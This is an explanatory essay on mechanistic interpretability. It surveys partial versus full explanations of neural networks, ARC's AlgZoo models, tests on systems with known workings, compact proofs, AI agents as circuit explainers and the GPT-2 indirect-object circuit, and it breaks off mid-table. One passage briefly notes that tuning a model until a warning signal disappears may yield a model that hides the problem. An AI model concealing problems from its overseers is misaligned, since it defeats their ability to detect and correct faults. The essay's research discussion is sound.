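Miłkowski argues that explanations of complex systems require simplification in principle, whereas many mechanists regard it as a concession to limited computers and data. A model as complex as the brain would be as hard to understand as the brain, a difficulty known as Bonini's paradox. The complete file of a network's weights is an extreme case, because it is as complex as the network it describes.

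Miłkowski compares two brain simulations. Blue Brain models part of the cortex of a 14-day-old rat in unprecedented detail. Spaun has 2.5 million simulated neurons and much less biological detail, but accounts for eight tasks. Which is more complete depends on what each is supposed to explain. Miłkowski argues that unless modellers identify the phenomenon they want to explain, it is difficult to establish whether a simulation explains anything and practically impossible to test it. Once they have, the explanation should include everything causally relevant to that phenomenon and nothing else. An explanation of a mousetrap doesn't need to name the company that made the metal parts, because a different supplier would not change how the trap catches mice.

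It can be difficult to identify the phenomenon that a mechanism is supposed to explain. Psychologists offered many explanations of how people answer the Wason task, a well-known reasoning puzzle. Later researchers argued that people were interpreting its ambiguous wording in different ways, so there may be several phenomena and no common mechanism. A chatbot's refusals could also be several phenomena. If the chatbot refuses some requests because of single words and others because of what the user seems to intend, a mechanism that fits the average refusal may fit neither kind.

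Researchers could also abuse the freedom to simplify by narrowing the behaviour until their explanation fits, for example by dropping the prompts on which a circuit fails. But with a network, unlike a brain, other people can test what was left out. They can run the dropped prompts, or ablate the parts that the explanation omits and measure how much the output changes.

### Conditions for a partial explanation

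These arguments suggest that we can reasonably accept a partial explanation of a network if researchers state the behaviour it explains, preferably as a contrast, and the range of inputs it covers, and test what each part does and how the parts work together. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (November 2026) sets out principles for making these tests more precise, drawn largely from mistakes neuroscientists have already made.

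Researchers should first ask how much a result depends on how they measured it. Some methods for visualising what a network responds to produce compelling pictures that are only weakly connected to its computation. The choice of which parts to study is also a hypothesis about which parts matter. In the prefrontal cortex, researchers could still read information about a task from the combined activity of many neurons after excluding every neuron that was individually selective for it. A study of selective neurons alone would have missed this. Researchers can guard against this mistake by also checking a neighbouring level, such as groups of units as well as single ones.

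Researchers must distinguish information that a system uses from information that is only present in it. They can read the category of an object a person is looking at from many parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predict how the person will classify it. In neural networks, researchers usually test whether information is used by removing or changing it and checking whether later computations change as expected. An explanation that rests only on finding information somewhere inside the model does not meet this requirement.

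An effect on behaviour shows that a part matters, but not what it does. If researchers suddenly silence an area in a zebra finch's brain, the bird's song is disrupted. If they destroy the area permanently, the bird recovers its song, because much of the immediate disruption came from disturbing other areas. Language models can also partly compensate for an ablated attention head. To test a causal role, researchers therefore need rival accounts of what the part does that predict different results.

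In Network A, the effect of ablating h2 to zero fits both the claim that h2 detects when both inputs are on and the claim that it measures how far their total exceeds 1. The two accounts agree when each input is 0 or 1, but they differ on (3, 0). A detector should give 0 there, since only one input is on, while a measure of the excess should give 2, which is the value h2 takes. The simpler detector account is still acceptable for inputs of 0 and 1, but anyone who offers it has to state that limit.

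Testing parts one at a time can also give the wrong idea of how they are organised. Before a mouse makes a planned movement, a region on each side of its brain shows preparatory activity. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the end of the waiting period. Each side could therefore maintain the activity alone and restore it in the other. A researcher who silenced only one side might have concluded that it was unnecessary. Researchers could make the same mistake about two attention heads that back each other up, unless they ablate both together.

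Finally, researchers should check which parts of an explanation still hold when the model changes. The paper cites studies of language models in which the algorithm stayed fairly consistent across training and model size, while the components implementing it changed. An explanation that names particular attention heads may therefore become outdated when a company retrains its model, even if its description of the algorithm's steps remains correct.

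A single study need not do all this. A study that claims only that a component affects an answer does not need to test how the components are organised. None of the tests requires the network's training history, but the explanation should correctly predict what happens when researchers alter the parts, on inputs within the stated range. Predicting the unaltered network's outputs is weaker evidence, as Hodgkin and Huxley recognised about their own equations.

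### Whether to aim for full understanding

Some interpretability researchers accept partial explanations as steps toward a complete one. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Gao, an OpenAI researcher expressing a personal view, defends the goal of fully understanding how neural networks work. Gao compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which gives small clues that may mislead, whereas a proper debugger can show a programmer at once that several assumptions were wrong.

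Gao's other main argument is that future AI systems will probably be very different from current ones. If nobody knows why a safety method works, nobody can tell when it will stop working. People who understand why it works have a better idea of which changes would break it. This is a good reason to look for mechanisms, but a weaker reason to demand complete explanations of them. Knowing why one safety method works is itself a partial explanation, and a full inventory of one model's components might be of little use for the next model.

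Gao concedes that there is no watertight definition of full understanding, but thinks researchers can measure progress without one. They can replace activations with values calculated from an explanation and see how much worse the model performs. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests, so researchers use weaker ones. Gao sees the smaller circuits found in models trained to be sparse as evidence of progress, and hopes for a fully interpretable model on the scale of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model.

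In the same month, Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it had turned away from complete reverse-engineering. It now chooses a problem that matters for safety, finds a task on which it can measure success, and tries the simplest methods first. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few features, many of them readable. It had reduced the rewriting error, but could not say how small the error had to be or what a smaller one meant. It learned more by testing the prediction that detectors built from these features would work better on unfamiliar kinds of data, which proved mostly false.

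The "ambitious" and "pragmatic" sides are closer than their labels suggest. Nanda commented on a draft of Gao's post, and the DeepMind team does not think ambitious work should stop. Both sides want to test explanations in ways that could prove them wrong. They disagree mainly about which tests are worth researchers' time. The DeepMind team wants to test whether an explanation helps with a task, while Gao wants to test how much of the model's computation it captures.

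A reply to Gao's post gives another reason to seek a deeper explanation. If developers keep adjusting a model until a warning signal disappears, they may end up with a model that hides the problem, whereas a deeper explanation might let them correct the cause. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* is sceptical of the whole project because researchers want a description that is both highly detailed and short enough to grasp, which may be impossible for a terabyte-sized model. This is a serious problem for explaining the whole model, but less so for explaining one behaviour, since most of the detail may be irrelevant to it.

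### Hidden structure

The most important objection to Gao's programme came in a comment under the post. The commenter considers several meanings of "full understanding". One is that a single person can answer any question about a model, which is impossible because the model has absorbed too much of the world's detail for one person to hold. A weaker meaning is that the person can answer any given question with enough time, by looking up the relevant parts. The commenter thinks a perfect answer would still require all the detail, because the person would have to show that "there's no hidden structure anywhere in the AI that invalidates your answer".

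Suppose Network A had a third hidden unit, h3 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 2), and its output were h1 − 2·h2 + 5·h3. On zeros and ones, h3 is always 0, so the explanation in terms of h1 and h2 accounts for every output. On (3, 0), h1 and h2 alone would give −1, but h3 is 1, so the output is 4. Tests that use only zeros and ones cannot reveal this difference.

The objection defeats any guarantee that rests on a partial explanation alone. Researchers who have found the circuit that makes a model refuse to give out passwords cannot conclude that the model will never give one out, because some other part of the model might override the circuit on an input they did not try. They also cannot conclude that this circuit is the only source of refusals.

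But the commenter's demand is a little too strong even for guarantees. If the inputs to the enlarged network always lie between 0 and 1, their total cannot exceed 2, so h3 is always 0. This proves that h3 is harmless in that range, whatever it does elsewhere. To be certain, people must rule out interference from every part, but they can sometimes do so for a part without understanding it. This is much harder in large networks, which have far more parts that interact.

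The objection does not refute claims with stated limits. For example, the claim that an induction head raises the probability of a repeated word stays true even if undiscovered parts change the final output. Structure that was inactive when the network produced a particular answer is also unlikely to undermine claims about that answer. In the enlarged network, h3 contributed nothing to the output for (1, 0), so an explanation of that output can leave h3 out.

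An incomplete explanation can also support statistical claims. If researchers draw 10,000 inputs at random from the stated range and their explanation fails on none of them, they can be 95 percent confident that it fails on fewer than about 3 in 10,000 inputs drawn the same way. But if one input in a million triggers a different mechanism, a sample of this size has a 99 percent chance of including no such input. The bound also doesn't apply to inputs chosen by someone trying to make the model misbehave.

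The commenter considers another, weaker goal for ambitious researchers, which is to give up certainty and promise only answers that are much more reliable than those from pragmatic methods. The commenter was once more hopeful about this but now thinks it is difficult in practice, partly because models compensate for ablated parts and contain heads that work against the answer. The commenter adds that researchers with this weaker goal might as well call their work pragmatic, but that is a point about labels. Whether more thorough explanations are more reliable is an empirical question, and the most direct way to study it is on networks small enough for a complete explanation to be conceivable.

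### From 10 weights to 432

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation working on AI safety theory, released a set of such networks called *AlgZoo* in January 2026. The models have between 8 and 1,408 weights and are trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. For ARC, explaining why a model is accurate means estimating its accuracy by reasoning from its weights, without running it on a sample of inputs.

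ARC also defines full understanding by counting surprises. A yes-or-no check that was equally likely to go either way adds one bit of surprise. The total also includes any surprise that remains about the model's accuracy, given the explanation. ARC counts an explanation as full understanding if this total is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the model during training, so that the explanation doesn't rely on more coincidences than training can account for.

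One of the models has ten weights and is trained to find the second-largest of two numbers, which is the smaller one. ARC divided the possible inputs into six regions. Within each region, the network compares the two numbers by multiplying each by a fixed coefficient and subtracting. In four regions the answer is always right. In the other two, the coefficients are equal to within about one part in 2,048, so the network makes mistakes only when the two numbers are almost equal. From this ARC calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Checking the signs and sizes of the weights added 14 bits of surprise, the four regions added 4, and the two near-equalities added 22. ARC thinks the total of 40 plausibly matches the amount of optimisation in training, and so is fairly comfortable calling this a full understanding.

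In another question under Gao's post, a mathematician asked whether researchers might find a valid explanation for every small region of the data and none for the whole. In the ten-weight model, the regional explanations together form a complete one. But the number of regions grows exponentially with a network's depth, so the method soon becomes useless. For a model with 32 weights, ARC had to use approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks, and it claims only that it "more-or-less" understands the result.

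The next model that ARC studied closely has 432 weights and 16 hidden units, and finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3 percent accuracy. ARC worked out roughly what five of the units do. One holds the largest number seen before the latest one, or zero if none was positive. Another holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds that value. After the sequence 3, 1, 5, for example, they hold about 3 and 2. ARC extended this idea to build a network by hand, with 22 hidden units and 99 percent accuracy. But it could not match most of the trained network's units to those of the hand-built one, and the errors in its approximations grew as it moved to more complicated units.

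The hand-built network shows how a network could do the task. Craver would distinguish this from showing how the trained network actually does it. ARC accordingly calls its explanation incomplete. It would consider it a major breakthrough to estimate this model's accuracy from its weights as well as random sampling does with the same amount of computing. ARC is still pursuing this work, and in *Returning to ARC* its incoming leader argues that people concerned with AI safety undervalue ambitious theoretical work of this kind, and expects the organisation to grow quickly.

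ARC had trouble with a network of only 432 weights, so a guarantee based on fully understanding a model with billions of weights looks very distant. Its account of the two units is still a sound partial explanation of what they compute. Someone could use it to predict the units' approximate values on a new sequence of ten numbers, but not to calculate how often the whole network gets the answer right. It would be better to estimate that by running the network on a few thousand sequences and counting the correct answers.

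## Tests on systems whose workings are already known

ARC has no known answer against which to check its account of each unit in its 432-weight network. Researchers can, however, test their methods on a system whose mechanism somebody already knows. If a method recovers that mechanism, they have some reason to trust it on other systems. If it produces a convincing but wrong explanation, they learn what sort of mistake to watch for.

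The idea of testing methods on systems whose workings are already known owes much to a 2002 essay by the biologist Yuri Lazebnik, "Can a biologist fix a radio?" Lazebnik imagined biologists studying radios the way they study cells. They would take many identical radios, shoot metal particles at them from close range, and note which damaged parts went with which faults. The resulting catalogue could be accurate without explaining how a radio works. Lazebnik's test of understanding was whether someone could fix a broken radio.

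### The Donkey Kong transistors

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, carried out a version of this experiment on the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. A nearly identical chip ran Atari's games console. The Visual6502 project had removed the 6502's casing, photographed the silicon under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors (tiny electronic switches) connect. A simulator based on this wiring diagram runs the original Atari games and records the state of every transistor at every moment.

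Jonas and Kording had a complete record of the microprocessor they studied, and could find its output for any program by running it. They also had an account of what its parts are for, which nobody has for a large trained network. The chip reads an instruction from memory, decodes it and activates the parts that carry it out. For example, it adds two numbers by sending the contents of two small stores, called registers, to an arithmetic unit. That unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Most computer science students learn this account, and Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether the standard methods of neuroscience would lead anyone to it.

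In "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?", Jonas and Kording used three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, in place of an animal's behaviours. They simulated ten seconds of each game with nobody playing. Then they disabled one transistor at a time, by forcing it permanently on, and checked whether the game still drew its first frame.

| Effect of disabling one transistor | Number of transistors |
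|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

The chip's transistors form adders and other general-purpose parts, and a game's program determines which of these it needs in its opening moments. That is how 186 transistors could each stop only one game, even though none is dedicated to Donkey Kong or any other game. A neuroscientist who found brain cells with this pattern might wrongly conclude that they specialise in one behaviour. The experiment correctly identified transistors that had to work for a game to start, but it did not show what they do. The same caution applies to a component of a language model whose ablation spoils one task and leaves two others intact. The experiment also forced transistors on rather than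 removing them, and forcing them off might have produced different counts.

The other methods did little better. One sorted the transistors into types by their wiring, and some of the types had recognisable jobs, though the chip has only one physical kind of transistor. Another compared each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors responded strongly to brightness, but none of the five that Jonas and Kording display has any direct role in setting it. Average activity across regions of the chip showed rhythms much like those in brain recordings, but they were by-products of the computation. Granger causality, which tests whether past activity in one region helps predict later activity in another, correctly showed that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds results, but for Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers.

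Jonas and Kording also compressed the activity of all the transistors into six signals. Two of these closely followed the chip's clock, and a third followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. The clock and the read-write signal are real features of the design, but someone who had found them still wouldn't know how the chip carries out an instruction.

Jonas and Kording suggest several reasons for these failures. A game uses many parts of the chip at once, so damage to very different parts can have the same effect. They would have learned more from disabling transistors if they had made the chip repeat one operation, such as addition. They also did not look for a hierarchy in which transistors form gates and gates form adders, and they were not testing any hypothesis about the design. If they had known that the chip contains adders, they could have searched for them.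 The study shows that complete data and a perfect simulator are not enough by themselves to produce an explanation. It does not show that experimenters could never work out a chip, because Jonas and Kording describe their use of the methods as naive.

### Adding on a clock face

Researchers can follow this advice with small neural networks by choosing a task that consists of a single operation. They often use modular addition, in which sums wrap round as they do on a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 3 = 1.

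Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113. The training data contained 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network first memorised the training sums, and after about 10,000 passes through the data it also began to get nearly all the other sums right. Nobody knew its mechanism in advance, but the researchers knew the mathematics of the task and could check every possible input.

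They concluded that the network places each number at an angle on a circle and adds the angles. If w is the angle that corresponds to a step of 1, the network starts with the sines and cosines of wa and wb and combines them using two standard identities:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

It then gives each candidate answer c a score, which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct:

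cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))·sin(wc)

For 10 + 3 on a 12-hour clock, w is 30°. The number 10 is at 300°, with cosine 0.5 and sine −0.866, and 3 is at 90°, with cosine 0 and sine 1. The first identity gives 0.5·0 − (−0.866)·1 = 0.866, and the second gives −0.866·0 + 0.5·1 = 0.5. The candidate 1 is at 30°, with cosine 0.866 and sine 0.5, so its score is 0.866² + 0.5² = 1. The candidate 2 scores 0.866, and the candidate 7, on the opposite side of the clock from 1, scores −1.

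With 113 numbers on one circle, the closest wrong answer would score 0.998, barely below the right answer's 1. The trained network uses five circles, each with the numbers in a different order, and adds the scores. If all five circles counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and an answer one too high would score about −2.

To test this explanation, the researchers replaced parts of the network with formulas. Of the 512 MLP units, 433 closely followed a formula involving only one of the circles. Replacing those units' activations with the formula's values had no effect on accuracy and raised the network's error measure by only 3 percent. When the researchers removed everything from the output scores except the five circles' contributions, the error fell by 70 percent. But when they removed the ten patterns of MLP activity that carry the sines and cosines, the network did worse than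 random guessing. These tests are demanding because the explanation has to predict both which changes will do harm and which will not. It passed them even though the other 79 MLP units fit the formulas less well.

Nanda and colleagues also used the explanation to study training. They measured how well the network performed using only the five circles, and found that the method began to form after about 1,400 passes. This was thousands of passes before the network's answers to unfamiliar sums improved, so no one could have detected it from the answers alone. The researchers still could not predict when the improvement would come.

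### Clocks and pizzas

This is only one of the ways transformers can do modular addition. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks on addition modulo 59. A standard transformer used the method above, which they call the Clock. A network trained with its attention fixed to be the same for every input also learned to get every sum right, but it used a different method, which they call the Pizza.

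The Pizza starts with the same circle, but averages the two points instead of adding their angles. For 10 + 3 on the 12-hour clock, the points are (0.5, −0.866) and (0, 1), and their average is (0.25, 0.067). This point is inside the circle at an angle of 15°, half the angle of the right answer. The averages for any one answer all lie on a line through the centre, so each answer has its own pair of opposite slices of the circle.

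The Pizza method works poorly for some pairs of numbers. Its score for the right answer is the Clock's score multiplied by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which is 0.26 for 10 and 3. For two numbers on opposite sides of the clock, such as 1 and 7, the average is the centre of the circle and every candidate answer scores zero. Using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order, largely makes up for this. The Pizza network got 32.8 percent of sums right with one circle and 91.4 percent with three.

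Zhong and colleagues could therefore tell the Clock and Pizza methods apart by checking whether the score for the right answer depended on the gap between the two numbers. They also kept only one circle of the Pizza network and compared its scores with both formulas. The Pizza formula accounted for 99 percent of the variation, but the Clock formula, which is wrong for this network, still accounted for 75 percent. Someone who had tested only the Clock formula might have thought it was a good explanation with a few details missing.

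In this case, knowing how a network was built helps to predict its mechanism. As the researchers moved from constant to normal attention, networks switched fairly sharply from the Pizza to the Clock, at a point that depended on their width. But this knowledge cannot replace examining the trained network. Only 34 percent of the one-layer transformers that got every sum right arranged the numbers in circles, and among deeper transformers, 6 to 12 percent did. Zhong and colleagues left a detailed analysis of the other methods for later work.

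McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one algorithm, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. Under this theorem, a few remainders can identify a number. For example, if a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Similarly, each group of units in the network narrows the answer down to a set of candidates, and the right answer is the one that appears in every set.

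Whether two networks have the same mechanism can therefore depend on the level of description. Someone who wants to alter the attention layer needs to know whether the network uses the Clock or the Pizza, but the shared algorithm is enough to predict how many circles a network needs as the numbers get larger. It implies that the number of circles will grow only with the logarithm of the number at which sums wrap, and the researchers' experimental results matched this prediction.

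Researchers can also miss a simple mechanism by using the wrong tool. Networks trained on modular multiplication had seemed much harder to interpret than those trained on addition, because they appeared to use all the frequencies. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), they appeared to do so only because researchers had used a mathematical transform suited to addition. A transform suited to multiplication reveals a simple pattern in which the network turns multiplication into the addition of exponents. In arithmetic that wraps at 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. The earlier failure to find a readable mechanism was poor evidence that none existed.

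### Thousands of explanations for one network

Another difficulty is that many explanations can fit one network. Méloux and colleagues tried every possible circuit in an XOR network, which was feasible because it had only two hidden layers of three units each. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly when cut out and run alone.

They then tried to interpret each unit in these circuits as a logic gate. Suppose a unit's activations for the inputs (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) are 0, 1, 1 and 2. The unit is an OR gate if any value above 0 counts as "on", but an AND gate if only 2 does. The researchers kept every interpretation that was consistent from one layer to the next. This left 45,543 interpretations, an average of about 536 per circuit.

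They also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for units that carried out its steps. They swapped activations between inputs and checked whether the output changed as it would if the network used that algorithm. With only two candidate algorithms, they found 159 perfect matches, including some for each. These swaps therefore did not settle which algorithm the network used.

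The number of circuit interpretations grew with the size of the network. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000. Every network had more than one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

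These figures probably overstate how many serious competing explanations a researcher would face. The network has only six hidden units, so many of the 85 circuits must overlap heavily. Also, a circuit that computes XOR when cut out of a network may not be the one the network relies on. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out, which should eliminate some candidates. They doubt that preferring the simplest explanation would be enough, because simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments.

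The study shows that reproducing a network's behaviour is not enough to show that a circuit is the mechanism behind it. Whether that matters depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues point out that someone who only wants to predict or control the network could accept any explanation that lets them do so. But the choice of explanation matters to anyone who relies on it outside its tested input range, as it did with Networks A and B.

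### Proofs that use the mechanism

Researchers can measure how good an explanation is without an answer key by checking how much work it saves. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models were right 99.92 percent of the time on average.

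In these models, a single attention head gives larger numbers more weight and copies the numbers to the output in proportion to their weights. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies its weight by about 3.4. For the sequence 5, 20, 18, 3, the number 20 gets about 12 times as much weight as 18, or 92 percent of the total, so the model outputs 20.

One way to prove that a model has at least a certain accuracy is to run it on all 16,777,216 possible sequences, which gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of how the model works. A shorter proof uses the model's structure. Gross and colleagues showed that if a model is right on certain sequences containing at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the sequences that mix them, so they had far fewer cases to check. Still shorter proofs use the fact that the weight the model gives a number depends mainly on the number's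 size. These proofs replace parts of the model with simpler approximations and assume the worst-case error from what the approximations leave out.

| Method of proof | Approximate number of calculations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the explanation in more detail | 2 million | 70.2% |
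| The same, with a cruder way of combining worst cases | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof takes about four million times fewer calculations than the first, and the guarantee drops by less than five percentage points. The third takes another 16 times fewer, but the guarantee drops by a further 25 points. The models' real accuracy stays the same. The guarantee weakens because the explanation isn't exactly right, and the proof has to treat every small omission as if it did as much harm as possible. In models where the weight depended more purely on size, proofs of the same length gave better guarantees. The gap between a model's real accuracy and its guaranteed accuracy can therefore indicate how faithful an explanation is.

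Gross and colleagues tried replacing several of a model's matrices with simple approximations, each close to the original. Their guarantee had to cover the worst case, in which the errors would combine into one orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and this made the guarantee useless. The researchers suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors do not add up in practice. If so, the problem is likely to be worse in models with many layers. Checking every input is not an option for those models either, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 possible ten-token prompts.

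*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a general way to score mechanistic explanations for accuracy and simplicity, whatever method produced them. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might replace worst-case proofs with estimates of typical behavior. ARC, which funded their project, has taken this approach with its AlgZoo models.

### AI agents as explainers

Explaining even these small networks took people a lot of work. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could do some of it. Their benchmark has 84 circuits with 163 components. The role of each component is known because every circuit comes from a short program, which a compiler turns into a transformer. Further training then makes the weights more like those of an ordinary network, while keeping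 each step of the program in a known place.

One program calculates what fraction of the letters so far are x, so the input c, x, a gives 0, 1/2, 1/3. In the transformer for this program, an MLP detects each x and an attention head computes the average. The agents received each circuit with five examples of inputs and outputs, so they did not have to find the circuits themselves. They had to assign every component one of five role labels, describe what it did and say what the whole circuit was for. For each component, an agent inspected activations, proposed a hypothesis, and wrote and ran code to test it, with up to three rounds of hypotheses.

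| Model behind the agent | Correct role labels | Quality of component descriptions (0 to 1) | Circuits whose task it identified | Code that ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The percentages for role labels overstate the agents' performance, because one label, "mapper", is correct for 72 of the 163 components, and an agent that always chose it would score 44 percent. The descriptions are a harder test, and the best agents earned under 60 percent of the available marks. Companies have since released stronger models, so the scores are mainly useful for showing where agents go wrong.

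Khan and colleagues examined 17 components closely and found that the three leading models almost always proposed hypotheses that fitted their observations, but had difficulty testing the hypotheses. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but nearly half its code failed to run. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote more reliable code but designed weaker tests, some of which did not check everything in the hypothesis.

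The researchers also gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, without telling it to follow these steps. It identified the tasks as often as the agent that followed them, about 77 percent of the time. But it intervened on the network in only 15 cases, and in four others it worked out the task from the examples without loading the model. A correct description of what a circuit does therefore doesn't show that an agent has found out how the circuit does it.

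Khan and colleagues also tested the agents on an ordinary language model, Llama-3-8B, using a ten-component circuit that adds three numbers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described eight components correctly and GPT-5.4 described six. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had given the best descriptions on the benchmark, got one right and seven wrong. It often mistook information that was merely present in a component for information that affected the answer. The test covered only one circuit, but the result suggests that success on systems with known answers may not carry over to ordinary models.

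### From small systems to large models

Known answers can also bias a test. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, warns that researchers who know the right answer may steer a method towards it and then credit the method. They also tend to choose systems with simple mechanisms, which favours methods that find simple mechanisms. The chip, the compiled programs and the network that adds on a circle all have short descriptions. Lillicrap and Kording argued that many trained networks may not. Large language models could be among them. A method could pass tests on simple systems and still produce a plausible but false short description of a network that has none.

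Lindsay recommends testing methods on trained networks that nobody yet understands. Researchers would use a method to form a hypothesis about a network, then run a new experiment to test what the hypothesis predicts. Earlier studies of this kind challenged a common assumption in neuroscience that units which respond strongly to one kind of input are especially important. In artificial networks, these units mattered much less than expected, and strong selectivity sometimes went with worse performance.

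Failures on known systems are a better guide to large models than successes. If disabling single parts can suggest a false specialisation in a chip with 3,510 transistors and perfect data, it can do so in a language model too. The success with modular addition depended on a network with one task and only 12,769 possible inputs. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem of multiple explanations might disappear in larger models, but argue that anyone who expects this has to show why.

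## Experiments on the inner workings of language models

When a language model has learned from ordinary text, no one knows its mechanisms in advance, so researchers who propose a circuit in it can only check the circuit against the model itself. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, distinguish methods that observe a network, for example by visualising its activations, from methods that intervene in it. Observation can suggest a mechanism, but to test it, researchers have to change something inside the model and see whether the output changes as the mechanism implies.

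Researchers have now run such tests for four years on one circuit in GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The circuit completes a simple kind of sentence.

### Twenty-six heads that pick a name

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. They generated the sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. The model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3 percent of 100,000 sentences. The gap between the two names' logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities, averaged 3.56. A gap of that size makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one (e^3.56 ≈ 35).

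A person could do the task by listing the names, crossing out any that appears twice and giving the one left. Wang and colleagues propose that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads carry out roughly this procedure.

| Group | Number of heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Record, at the word after the first "John", that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token and induction heads | 7 | Signal, at the second "John", that the name has appeared before, and where |
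| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | 4 | Carry this signal to the end of the sentence, where it steers the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | 3 | Copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Copy the name if the name movers are missing |

The researchers found these heads by working backwards from the output, using a method they call path patching. They ran the model on a sentence about Mary and John, but replaced the activation sent along one route, from a single head to a chosen later component, with the one that head produces when the sentence contains three different names. If the logit gap shrank, that route had carried information about which name was repeated. Three heads near the end of the model had a large direct effect on the gap. On average, they gave 59 percent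 of their attention to the right name. In a separate test, the name they attended to was among their top five outputs more than 95 percent of the time, against less than 20 percent for an average head. The researchers then looked for the heads that influence these three, and continued back towards the input in the same way.

To test the circuit as a whole, the researchers ablated every attention head outside it, replacing each head's activation with its average over sentences with three different names. These averages preserve the grammar but remove the information about who is mentioned twice. The logit gap fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit's 26 heads kept 87 percent of it. The researchers left the MLPs intact in this test. When they ablated all the MLPs after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task, so the circuit explains only what the attention heads contribute.

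If the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, as the proposed mechanism holds, then repeating both names should also cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted "Mary had a good day" before the mention of John's gift, and the model assigned the wrong name a higher probability 23.4 percent of the time, up from 0.7 percent. With an extra sentence about John instead, the error rate was only 0.4 percent, so the longer text was not the cause. They acknowledge that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit, and that they do not fully understand what the heads do on these sentences.

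### The errors that the circuit misses

GPT-2 small also makes mistakes on the ordinary sentences. In September 2026, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, examined whether the circuit makes the same ones. They began with the usual faithfulness score, F, calculated from the average logit gap between the right and wrong names. It is 0 for an empty circuit and 1 for a circuit that matches the whole model, and the 26 heads scored 0.956. (The 87 percent from 2022 came from a simpler measure and other prompts, so the two figures are not comparable.)

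The circuit is nearly perfect by this standard. It also gave the same answer as the model on 99.5 percent of the prompts that the model got right, but on only 15.2 percent of those the model got wrong. Because there are only two names to choose from, the circuit gave the right name on the other 84.8 percent of the model's errors.

This is not visible in the overall average because the model makes errors on only 884 of 100,000 prompts. The two agreement rates combine to 98.8 percent. Someone who knew nothing about the model's internals and always predicted the name that appears once would agree with the model 99.1 percent of the time. Overall agreement is therefore not enough to distinguish an account of how this model works from an account of how to do the task correctly.

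Zhang and colleagues ran the same test on circuits from three automated methods, which select individual connections between components. All three are designed to match the model's full range of output probabilities, including on prompts where the model is wrong.

| Circuit | Size | F | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' circuit | 26 heads | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
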